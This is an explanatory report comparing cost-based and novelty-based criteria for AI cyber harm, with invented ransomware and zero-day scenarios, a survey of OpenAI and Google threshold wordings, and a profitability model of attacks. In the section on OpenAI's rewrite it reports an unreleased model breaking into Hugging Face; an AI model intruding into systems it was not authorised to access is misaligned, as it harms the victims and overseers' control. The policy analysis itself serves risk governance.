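# Cheaper, Larger-Scale Attacks and Novel Attacks as Criteria for AI Cyber Harm

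## Two ways AI could make cyberattacks worse

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, damage the system, or lock its owner out and demand money. The artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies sell for writing software can also do much of an attacker's work. They can do more of it when they run as agents, programs in which a model takes an action on a computer, receives the result and picks its next action, with little or no human direction.

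AI can make familiar cyberattacks cheaper, faster and more numerous. It can also enable attacks that few or no people could carry out before, such as breaking into well-defended software through a flaw its maker had never noticed. AI developers and their regulators have to decide which of these to treat as hazards, because that decision determines at what point a model needs extra safeguards.

### What an attack consists of

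Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For example, a login page might accept an empty password. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak security procedures and internal controls in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, so by its definition an office that never closes the accounts of departed staff is vulnerable even if its software has no flaws. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control, such as a short script that submits the empty password.

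How much a defender can do about a flaw depends on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch (an update that repairs the flaw) exists. People also use the word for the exploit. The name refers to the "zero days" the maker has had to fix the problem (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The empty password on the login page is a zero-day while an attacker knows about it and the company that wrote the page does not. An n-day is a vulnerability already made public, usually with a patch that some users have not installed. The empty-password flaw becomes an n-day when the company announces it, and it stays dangerous for every customer who puts off the update.

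Targets vary as much as flaws do. A hardened target is a system with strong, maintained defences, for example a bank's payment server with every patch in place, a second login check for each employee and staff who watch for intruders around the clock. There is no agreed line where "hardened" begins. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), found limited consensus among AI developers on what counts as good security practice, even though several of them refer to well-defended systems in their safety rules. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

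Getting in is only part of the work. An attack chain is the ordered series of steps from finding a target to profiting from it or doing damage: a gang that extorts a firm has to find it, get inside, spread through its network, lock its files and collect the money. Security specialists often use a version with seven stages, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, adopted for their work at Google DeepMind:

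1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target;
2. weaponization, or preparing the exploit and any malicious software;
3. delivery of that material to the target;
4. exploitation of the vulnerability;
5. installation of something that lets the attacker stay;
6. command and control, or directing the compromised machines from outside;
7. actions on objectives, such as copying or destroying data.

Some stages of an attack cost more than others. A bottleneck is the step whose cost or need for scarce skill limits how many attacks people make. If a gang can list a thousand vulnerable firms in an hour but needs two days of a skilled person's time to work through each firm's network, those two days are the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues count any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources as a bottleneck, so a single attack can have several. Under either definition, AI's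 effect depends heavily on which step it helps with. If AI eliminates the cost of a step that accounts for 60% of the total, the same budget pays for two and a half times as many attacks, compared with about 2% more if the step accounts for 2%.

### Measuring what AI adds

Criminals had search engines, published exploits and ready-made hacking tools before they had AI models, so what matters for safety decisions is the difference a model makes. Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can do with an AI system compared with a stated baseline, meaning the tools and prices the attacker would face without that system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional tools as its baseline. It defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) beyond what those tools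 allow. If a student can break into two of ten practice networks with ordinary tools and six with a model's help, the uplift is four networks.

Rodriguez and colleagues split uplift into two kinds. Capability uplift improves people's skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. These kinds resemble the two ways AI can make attacks worse, but they don't match them exactly. If a model helps a beginner carry out an attack that experts have performed for years, the beginner has gained a new capability, but defenders already know the attack well. The practical effect is that more people can carry it out, so the case is closer to cheaper, larger-scale attacks than to novel ones.

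Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and models already pose. A new model that writes fraudulent emails no better than a free one anybody can download adds almost no marginal risk. The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives an attacker without any AI model and an attacker with only 2023 models as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes "pre-AI" baselines like these from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and it documents that developers don't consistently specify which they use.

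In the student's case, the size of the increase depends on the baseline. Suppose four models released one after another raise the number of networks the student can enter from two to three, then four, five and six. Each model adds one network compared with its predecessor, which a developer might reasonably call small, but the last model adds four compared with the world before AI. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could release all four without ever finding a large increase.

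Developers act on such measurements by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. For instance, a company might promise to offer a model only to vetted security firms once the model can break into a fully patched corporate network without human guidance. Thresholds can also be based on the computing power used in training or on an estimate of the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that computing power is the easiest to measure but only a rough guide to danger, while a risk estimate is the most direct measure but hard to make reliably. Capability falls between the two and is the most common choice for cyber risk.

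### Two invented attacks

The difference between a cheap attack and a new one is easier to see when the totals are equal. The two cases below and their figures are invented.

In the first scenario, four criminals attack 5,000 small firms, including dental practices, hauliers and accountants. All of them use the same remote-access program, which lets staff log in from home, and none has installed a patch its maker published five months ago. An exploit for the unpatched flaw is also public. Working by hand, the group could try 50 firms in a month and get into five. With AI agents doing the routine steps at many firms at once, it tries all 5,000 and gets into 500. The average victim loses $60,000 in ransom, repairs and lost business.

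The second group targets one company, which processes card payments for several thousand shops. The company installs patches within hours, requires a second login check and has staff monitoring its network day and night. Nobody in the group has the skill to find a new way in. They use an AI model to search the code of a program the company relies on, and the model finds a flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about. The group gets in, stays for nine days and causes $30 million in losses.

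| Case | Targets tried | Targets entered | Loss per victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published techniques, by hand | 50 | 5 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Published techniques, with AI agents | 5,000 | 500 | $60,000 | $30 million |
| Hardened system, without AI | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Hardened system, with an AI-found zero-day | 1 | 1 | $30 million | $30 million |

A dentist who loses $60,000 and two weeks of appointments may have no insurance and no one on staff who knows what to do, so a loss that is tiny on a national scale can close the practice. The payment company has lawyers, insurers and a security team and will probably survive, although thousands of shops may be unable to take cards while it recovers.

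The first case is frustrating for defenders because an available update would have kept the group out of any of the 5,000 firms. The difficulty is getting thousands of separate owners to install it before the agents attack. Some of the firms had probably been safe until then only because they were too small to be worth attacking. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Frontier Model Forum executive director Meserole (2026) expects this protection to weaken. As more of the attack chain is automated, attackers will be able to reach thinly defended targets that were once not worth a skilled attacker's effort. Outside help would also run short, since 500 firms would be calling the same specialists in the same month.

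The payment company's team, by contrast, had no update to install. It could still realistically hope to notice an intruder inside its systems and limit what the intruder could reach, because a zero-day gets an attacker past one defence and a well-run system has others behind it.

Total damage is $30 million in both cases. In the first, the loss is roughly proportional to the number of firms breached, so it would halve if half the firms updated in time and double if the agents found another 5,000. In the second, the loss could have been almost nothing if the night shift had spotted the intrusion in its first hour, or several times larger if the group had used the same flaw against other companies that run the program. The second kind of attack can also lead to the first. Once the maker of the program learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, the zero-day becomes an n-day, and a group like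 the first one can look for firms that haven't updated.

### The cost criterion and the novelty criterion

Under the cost criterion, AI counts as a cyber hazard when it makes known attacks much cheaper, faster or more numerous. The main reason for this criterion is that most losses come from known techniques, so anything that greatly increases their use also increases the largest source of harm.

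Under the novelty criterion, AI counts as a cyber hazard only when it enables attacks that were previously infeasible or very rare. The main reason for this criterion is that new techniques defeat defences that nobody has prepared for them.

The cost criterion relies on a claim about where the money goes, and good figures for that are hard to find. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that companies may overstate their losses, because some of the revenue moves elsewhere instead of disappearing, while estimates can miss the damage to suppliers and customers. The argument also assumes that cheaper attacks lead to more attacks, which depends on the economics of crime. The claim behind the novelty criterion is easier to accept for the first days of an attack than for the months after it, when defenders have had time to respond.

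The two criteria give opposite results for the first invented case. A model that lets four people attack 5,000 firms is clearly a hazard under the cost criterion, but not under the novelty criterion, because a competent person could already do the same to any single firm. The second case meets the novelty criterion, at least on a natural reading. It is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because human experts do find zero-days, which Rodriguez and colleagues say can take months of expert research. One could say that AI merely lowered the price of an existing service. The novelty criterion therefore has to cover attacks that were very scarce as well as those that were impossible, because a steep enough fall in price gives a new ability to a group that could never have hired the expert.

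For a developer, the choice between the two criteria largely determines when restrictions begin. Suppose a company's tests show that this year's model can run the first attack but that only next year's can run the second. Under the cost criterion, the company has to restrict this year's model, perhaps by blocking certain requests or selling the full version only to customers it has checked. Under the novelty criterion, it can sell the model freely for another year. During that year, criminals could use the agents against small firms, but the contractors who look after those firms could use the same agents to find and fix every out-of-date program. An early restriction could take the agents away from both groups. Most commitments to rules like these are voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

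A developer can include both criteria in its safety framework, the document that sets out its thresholds and safeguards. They can be alternatives that trigger the same response, or a lower and a higher tier. Several developers already combine them, in wording that varies from firm to firm. The criterion for cheaper attacks is still harder to measure. A single convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something nobody could do before, but to show that a model makes known attacks "much" cheaper, someone has to choose a baseline, measure the saving and decide how large a saving is too large. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question the closely related matter of how to define uplift that comes from many novices each gaining a little, as against uplift that lets one actor carry out a large-scale attack.

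## How AI developers' safety frameworks word the two criteria

OpenAI and Google have each published several versions of their cyber thresholds since late 2023. Both began with a rule about making ordinary attacks cheaper, and both have since reworded it. As a result, a model able to run the invented attack on 5,000 small firms would cross some versions but not others.

### OpenAI, 2023: a twofold time saving

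The earliest of these documents, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The medium level for cybersecurity covered a model that "increases the productivity of operators by an efficiency threshold (e.g. >2x time saved)". Operators are the people who carry out an attack. The tasks OpenAI listed included turning a known exploit into a working attack, moving through a victim's network, picking out valuable information and avoiding detection. This is a very plain version of the cheaper-attacks criterion, because a model can meet it without doing anything new. Evaluators could in principle check whether a model qualifies by timing the work.

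OpenAI reasoned that few people have the skill to carry out a cyberattack and that they generally learn it by experience, so a model that replaces a professional or speeds one up would "improve the quality or quantity of attacks". It applied this reasoning to unsophisticated groups too, even those that buy their tools and rely on phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files).

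The high level was about difficulty. A model reached it by producing proofs of concept, code showing that an exploit works, for "high-value exploits against hardened targets" with no human help, or by carrying out an operation of that kind from start to finish when given a detailed strategy. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was a zero-click attack on an iPhone, which takes over the phone without its owner tapping anything. Such exploits are scarce, and OpenAI expected a model that supplied them to help attackers of many skill levels. It didn't expect this of a model that found weaker flaws, because attackers could already buy those cheaply and so weren't held back by a lack of them.

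At OpenAI's critical level, a model could develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects" without human help or, given only a general goal, invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets. Here OpenAI gave its main argument for the novelty criterion, that novel operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

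OpenAI's 2023 document included both criteria, but only the one closer to novelty could prevent a release, because the restrictions applied only to the upper levels. The company would release a model if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one that scored high or below. A model that saved attackers half or even nine-tenths of their time could therefore be released as long as it stayed below high. In the invented cases, the agents that worked through 5,000 unpatched firms would have rated medium, since none of the firms was a hardened target, and OpenAI could have sold the agents without further safeguards. The model that found an unknown flaw in the payment company's software would probably have rated high.

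### OpenAI, 2025: existing harms at one level, new harms at the next

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April 2025, has only two levels, high and critical. The company dropped low and medium because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work, which also removed the twofold time saving. It defined the remaining levels in terms close to the two criteria. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a risk vector is a route by which harm can occur. Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of severe harm by a "qualitatively new" route with "no ready precedent". In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said more simply that high capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

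OpenAI now rates a model as high in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two examples of how a model might do this: automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI feared that AI would shift the balance between attackers and defenders by multiplying the volume of existing attacks.

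This gave the cost criterion consequences it had lacked in 2023. OpenAI committed to having strong safeguards against misuse before releasing a high-capability model, and safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it widely inside the company. For critical capability, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

The agents in the 5,000-firm case are hard to place under this wording. They meet the general test because they remove a bottleneck to scaling, but neither of OpenAI's two examples fits them well, since the firms were not reasonably hardened and the flaw was already public. The payment company's case fits the example about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, provided the model also did the exploiting. It would not reach critical, because the model broke one system with people directing it. An attack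 that meets the novelty criterion can therefore be rated high, so the cyber thresholds separate the two criteria less cleanly than the general definitions do.

The critical test became easier to meet. In 2023 a model had to produce zero-day exploits across all software projects, and in 2025 it has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The wording of the alternative route, inventing and carrying out new strategies, did not change, nor did the remark that novel operations are unpredictable and scarce.

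OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which also limits what the cost criterion covers. At the invented average loss of $60,000 per firm, it would take about 1.7 million victims to reach even $100 billion. The framework therefore covers cheap attacks on small organisations only if there are an enormous number of them or if some do far more damage than the average.

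### The "net new" test

OpenAI explains most clearly how cost relates to novelty in its criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. It is net new if, without frontier AI, nobody could use existing tools, such as those available in 2021, to bring about the outcome, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

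Under this definition, an outcome can be new even if every technique behind it is old. An attack that experts have carried out for years becomes net new when beginners can do it, when one group can do it to thousands of victims, or when it costs a small fraction of what it used to. The campaign counts as net new because four people using 2021 tools could not have attacked 5,000 firms in a month on the same budget. It still counts even though a competent person could already have broken into any one of the firms, because that person could not have broken into 500 of them in a month.

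The test has less influence than its wording suggests. OpenAI uses it to choose categories of risk, not to decide whether a particular model is high or critical, and cybersecurity is already on the list. The other criteria also fit small attacks poorly, since damage that is felt at once or can't be undone describes a crippled power grid better than repeated thefts from dental practices, many of which recover. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing these criteria in part, so the idea has some acceptance beyond one company.

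### A paraphrase closer to novelty

In December 2025 the company gave a different account of what high meant. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a model that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or one that can meaningfully assist with complex and stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. (A remote exploit works over a network, without physical access to the machine.)

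This version does not mention bottlenecks, scaling or volume. Zero-days, which the April cyber thresholds mentioned only at critical, now appear at high. To reach critical, a model must have zero-day capability across many critical systems and without human help. The thresholds no longer cover the 5,000-firm attack, because it involved no zero-day, no well-defended system and no particular stealth.

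OpenAI did not present the post's wording as an amendment to the Preparedness Framework, and it referred readers to the framework for how it measures the level. But the post was the company's explanation of what it was preparing for. Under the framework, a model that made ordinary attacks a hundred times more numerous could reasonably count as high-capability, but someone who read only the post would conclude that it did not.

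### OpenAI's version for regulators, and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* returned to the April 2025 wording in 2026. The company wrote it to meet legal obligations, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. The framework defines the risk of cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. Its examples range from automated vulnerability discovery to attack scaling, so the definition covers both of the ways AI can make attacks worse. However, the word "sophisticated" narrows the definition. The attack on 5,000 firms, for example, was large in scale but not at all sophisticated.

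Three tiers follow the definition. Tier 1 covers models that add nothing to public resources, but also models that give material technical help to active operations using known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 repeats the 2025 wording for high and adds that the help goes to "small organizations". Its examples join the two criteria with an "and", describing a model that can scale up the volume of existing attacks and also show technical novelty in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On a strict reading, a model that could only scale up attacks would not match. Tier 3 repeats the wording for critical.

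The damage threshold is much lower here than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which includes risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. At $60,000 a firm, $1 billion in losses would take about 16,700 victims, which automated agents might plausibly reach. But the definition leaves open whether that many separate break-ins by one group would count as a single incident.

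In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios described most of the framework as dating from 2023. That is fair for the critical cyber test, which changed little in 2025, but not for the high test. OpenAI noted that month that it had first published the framework well before models came near such capabilities.

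The rewritten version does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. When OpenAI first applied the critical label in September, its *Path to Astra* explained that the label meant finding unknown flaws and exploiting them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which is the 2025 test in everyday language. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that the old labels were still in use in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published later that month, covers how the company contains, monitors and releases its models at each stage of development.

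### Google: from weakly defended firms to expected harm

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". The original set, published by its AI laboratory in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), had two for cybersecurity. A model reached the autonomy level if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture", meaning those with weak defences. It reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

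The autonomy level described the 5,000-firm case almost exactly. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but argued that automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale. The enablement level also concerned attacks that experts could already mount, so neither level required a model to do something that no human attacker could do.

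Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) put cost into the thresholds themselves. The autonomy level covered a model that could "drastically reduce the cost (e.g. through full automation)" of attacks on weakly defended organisations. A new uplift level, which replaced the one about amateurs, covered significant help with high-impact attacks, resulting in "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". High-impact attacks included stealing data from strongly defended organisations, disrupting their key systems, and causing large and predictable effects on critical infrastructure. Google's concern had shifted from amateurs, in the 2024 version, to fairly well-resourced attackers who would strike important targets more often because each attack cost them less.

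The cost criterion is more prominent here than anywhere else in these documents. Both cyber levels were about price, and one included a number. Google called the levels conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. It expected cyber defence to improve as models reached these levels, so it recommended only moderate security for the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could use with the safeguards removed).

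Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven months later in September, replaced both levels with a single cyber threshold for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google gave no reason for the change in the document, whose section on past changes lists only the dates of earlier versions. The company probably wanted one standard for all misuse, since the thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for harmful manipulation end with the same phrase about additional expected harm at severe scale.

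Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the number of $2 billion attacks from one a year to three, it adds $4 billion a year in expected harm. A model that creates a 10% yearly chance of a $40 billion attack that nobody could mount before also adds $4 billion. A cheaper attack and a new one therefore count equally when they add the same expected harm, so Google no longer has to choose between the criteria.

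This change leaves small firms less well covered. "Expected harm at severe scale" could mean that many modest losses can add up to a severe total, or that each incident must itself be severe. Elsewhere in version 3.0, Google says it will judge safeguards by whether they have reduced the increase in "likelihood of severe harm" to an acceptable level, which favours the second reading. The threshold also applies only to "high impact" attacks, a term the new version doesn't define. The 2024 text would have covered a model that automated attacks on 5,000 dental practices and hauliers, but the current text probably would not.

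In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the cyber wording but raised the recommended security for models that fit it, to better protect them from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for AI misbehaviour and AI research, although cheap attacks on poorly defended organisations would seem to cause harm of this kind too. Google said it might add more thresholds later.

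### The wordings compared

The table gives the tests from each document, sorted by the criterion they come closest to. Some entries could arguably go in either column.

| Document | Date | Cost wording | Novelty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Medium: ">2x time saved" on key tasks | High: "high-value exploits against hardened targets". Critical: zero-days across all software, or novel strategies |
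| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Fully automated opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | None as such; amateurs able to carry out severe attacks |
| Google, version 2.0 | February 2025 | Drastically lower cost against weak defences; tenfold lower cost for high-impact attacks | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Critical: zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or novel strategies |
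| Google, version 3.0, unchanged in Google, version 3.1 | September 2025, April 2026 | None separately; "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None separately; the same phrase applies |
| OpenAI, post describing high | December 2025 | None | Zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or help with complex, stealthy intrusions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 | Tier 2: the April 2025 wording for high, applied to small organisations | Tier 3: the wording for critical |

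OpenAI removed the table's twofold example in April 2025, and Google removed the tenfold test that September. OpenAI describes the tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework as an attempt to quantify capabilities, but the cyber descriptions contain no figures.

The rest of the wording depends mostly on the adjectives that describe the target. Depending on the document, a target may be "hardened", "reasonably hardened" or "well-defended", or may have a "limited" or "strong" security posture. A developer must decide which targets count as reasonably hardened before it can say whether a model beats them, and the Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus on good security practice. One evaluator might count a firm that installs patches monthly and requires a second login check as reasonably hardened, while another might not.

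### Cheaper than what?

A cost criterion also needs a baseline, and the frameworks use different ones. OpenAI's net new test uses tools such as those available in 2021 as its baseline. Its high threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year, although the equivalent biological threshold specifies 2021. Version 2.0 of Google's framework compared the cost of cyber attacks with the cost to someone using 2024 AI technology, but compared biological and chemical risks with a world without generative AI. Version 3.0 applies the no-generative-AI baseline to all misuse.

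The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the threshold. In a hypothetical example, an attack on a strongly defended company costs $1 million with pre-AI tools, $500,000 with 2024 AI tools and $80,000 with a new model. Compared with the 2024 tools, the new model cuts the cost by a factor of about 6, which does not meet a tenfold test. Compared with the pre-AI tools, it cuts the cost by a factor of 12.5, which does. Google's September 2025 revision therefore made its threshold easier to cross in one respect, by choosing an earlier baseline, but it also removed the measure that would have shown a crossing clearly.

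Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI and Google can both take rival models into account. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Google considers what other public models can do, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. Both companies can therefore use a pre-AI baseline to decide that a model is dangerous, and a baseline that includes other AI models to decide how strongly to safeguard it. This matters a good deal for cheaper attacks, since several models may offer roughly the same saving within a few months of each other.

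### What "automating" leaves out

OpenAI's examples of high capability both begin with "automating", and Google's 2024 autonomy level required full automation. This wording can miss large gains for human attackers. For example, a skilled intruder might need 16 hours to work through each firm's network. If a model that suggests every step cut this to two hours, the intruder could attack eight times as many firms in the same time. A person would still direct the whole operation, so the model would not have automated an attack from end to end.

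OpenAI's 2023 medium level would easily have covered an eightfold saving for a human operator, since its threshold was twofold. The April 2025 wording covers it only through the general phrase about removing bottlenecks, because neither example describes a human working faster. Google's February 2025 revision addressed such savings more directly. Full automation became one example of how a model might cut costs, and the test for high-impact attacks did not mention automation, but it required a tenfold saving, so an eightfold one would still have fallen short.

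OpenAI's choice is defensible because automation removes the limit that human working hours place on attacks. The intruder in the example can break into four firms in an eight-hour day and would need 250 working days for a thousand, whereas agents working in parallel might do them all in a week. Automation is also easier to test, because an evaluator can run a model on a practice network without recruiting human attackers and timing them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted evaluations that could keep up with more frequent model releases, and studies with human participants are slow.

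That defence works better for attacks on thousands of small firms than for attacks on a few important ones. A team attacking a hospital group or a power company doesn't need to hit a thousand targets, so making it eight times faster could be serious even while people still do part of the work. AI will usually be able to give this kind of help before it can fully automate the work, so a threshold that requires full automation is likely to be reached too late for these targets. The December 2025 paraphrase partly addresses this with the words "meaningfully assist", but only for complex and stealthy intrusions. For other attacks, an evaluator applying the April 2025 wording has to decide whether cutting a 16-hour job to two hours "removes" a bottleneck or only shrinks it.

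## How a lower cost per attack leads to more attacks

A rule that restricts AI models for making known attacks cheaper makes sense only if cheaper attacks lead to more attacks. There is reason to expect this of criminals who want money. An attack is worth making when it brings in more than it costs on average, so a fall in cost makes some new victims worth attacking. The number of new victims and their combined wealth depend on how value is spread among potential victims and on which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper. Security economists also have reasons to think that many attacks would lose money even if they cost much less.

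### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack on a firm costs $10,000 and works one time in ten. If the attackers can get $200,000 out of the firm once they are inside, each attempt brings in $20,000 on average and is worth making. If they can get only $50,000, each attempt brings in $5,000 on average and they lose half their money. In general, an attack pays when

p × v > c

where p is the probability of success, v is the victim's value to the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. Dividing both sides by p shows that a victim is worth attacking when v is greater than c/p, which in this example is $100,000.

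*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives the same condition, that the expected gain minus the cost must be above zero. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, averages the gain over all attempts, including the failures. His cost includes finding suitable victims, breaking in, and turning access into money. The value v counts only what the attackers end up with, which can be much less than what the victim loses.

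Because the threshold is c/p, an AI agent can be a worse hacker than a human specialist and still be the better investment. If the specialist's attempt costs $10,000 and works one time in ten, while the agent's costs $100 and works one time in a hundred, using the agent lowers the smallest payout worth pursuing from $100,000 to $10,000. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents don't need to be expert hackers because criminals can afford to fail repeatedly when each attempt is cheap.

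Attackers may have to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit for it before they reach their first victim, and they pay for this once however many people use the program. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus this initial cost. It estimates that with an initial cost of just $1,000, attackers would need to reach at least several thousand users to expect any profit. Breaking a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. The initial cost has therefore protected little-used software, even though such software is often badly defended.

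The initial cost has been high because people write each exploit for one flaw. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a study by the research organisation RAND found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. If AI cuts that to a few hours, programs with far fewer users become worth attacking, just as smaller firms do when each attempt costs less.

### Counting the new victims

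A few victims are usually worth far more than the rest. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, points out that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull up the average. A common way to describe such a spread is the Pareto distribution, in which the number of victims worth more than an amount x is

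A ÷ x^α

Here A sets the overall number of victims, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly that number falls as the amount rises. At α = 2, one in 100 victims worth more than $10,000 is also worth more than $100,000. At α = 1.2, about one in 16 is, so a few very valuable victims account for a larger share of the total value.

Attackers want every victim worth more than c/p. Putting c/p in place of x gives the number of worthwhile targets:

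A × (c/p)^(−α)

If p stays the same, this number is proportional to c^(−α), so a tenfold cut in cost multiplies it by 10^α, which is about 16 at α = 1.2 and 100 at α = 2.

To find what these targets are worth together, divide them into narrow bands by value. The band between x and x + dx contains α × A × x^(−α−1) × dx victims, each worth x. Multiplying the number in each band by x and adding up all the bands above c/p gives a total value of

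α/(α − 1) × A × (c/p)^(1−α)

which is proportional to c^(1−α). A tenfold cut in cost multiplies the total by 10^(α−1), or about 1.6 at α = 1.2 and 10 at α = 2. This formula works only when α is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the largest victims count for so much that the sum is infinite. In reality there is always a largest victim, so the total would be finite, but most of it would already have been worth attacking and cheaper attacks would add less still.

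The table applies these formulas to the firms in the example, where one attempt in ten succeeds, assuming that 1,000 firms are worth more than $100,000 each to an attacker. The figures are invented.

| Exponent | Cost per attempt | Smallest worthwhile victim | Worthwhile targets | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.2 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 | $600 million |
| α = 1.2 | $1,000 | $10,000 | about 15,800 | about $950 million |
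| α = 2 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 | $200 million |
| α = 2 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 | $2 billion |

With α at 1.2, about 94% of the firms on the longer list are new, but they hold only about 37% of the value, or about $24,000 each on average. If attackers try every firm worth attacking and succeed with one in ten, the number of firms they break into rises from 100 to nearly 1,600, and the amount they take rises from $60 million to about $95 million.

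The harm probably grows by more than the attackers' takings, because victims also pay for repairs and lose business. If each break-in costs its victim another $50,000, the total harm in the example rises from $65 million to about $174 million, a factor of 2.7, while the takings rise by a factor of 1.6. The gap between harm and takings can be much larger in real attacks. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself in 2017, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that it caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. A developer who judged that attack by its earnings would have greatly underestimated the harm.

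### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, whatever the victim's size. Richer firms tend to buy better defences, so attacking them probably costs more. That makes the number of worthwhile targets more sensitive to cost. For example, suppose the cost rises with the square root of the victim's value. Cutting it tenfold at every size then lowers the threshold a hundredfold. At α = 1.2, this gives about 250 times as many worthwhile targets, compared with 16 times as many if the cost is the same for all victims.

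Other assumptions raise the estimate. The Pareto pattern usually fits only the upper end of a distribution, so there may be fewer small firms than the formula predicts. The estimate also assumes that attackers can tell what a victim is worth, that there are enough attackers to try every worthwhile target, and that defenders don't improve their security when attacks increase. Finally, it assumes that victims stay equally valuable, although a stolen password may sell for less once thousands of other criminals are selling passwords too.

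The exponent matters as much as any of these. At α = 1.2, a tenfold cut in the cost per attack mostly produces many small crimes, while at α = 2 it also multiplies the money at stake by ten. The right exponent may differ between kinds of attack, since ransom demands depend on a firm's income, while how many card numbers can be stolen depends on its number of customers.

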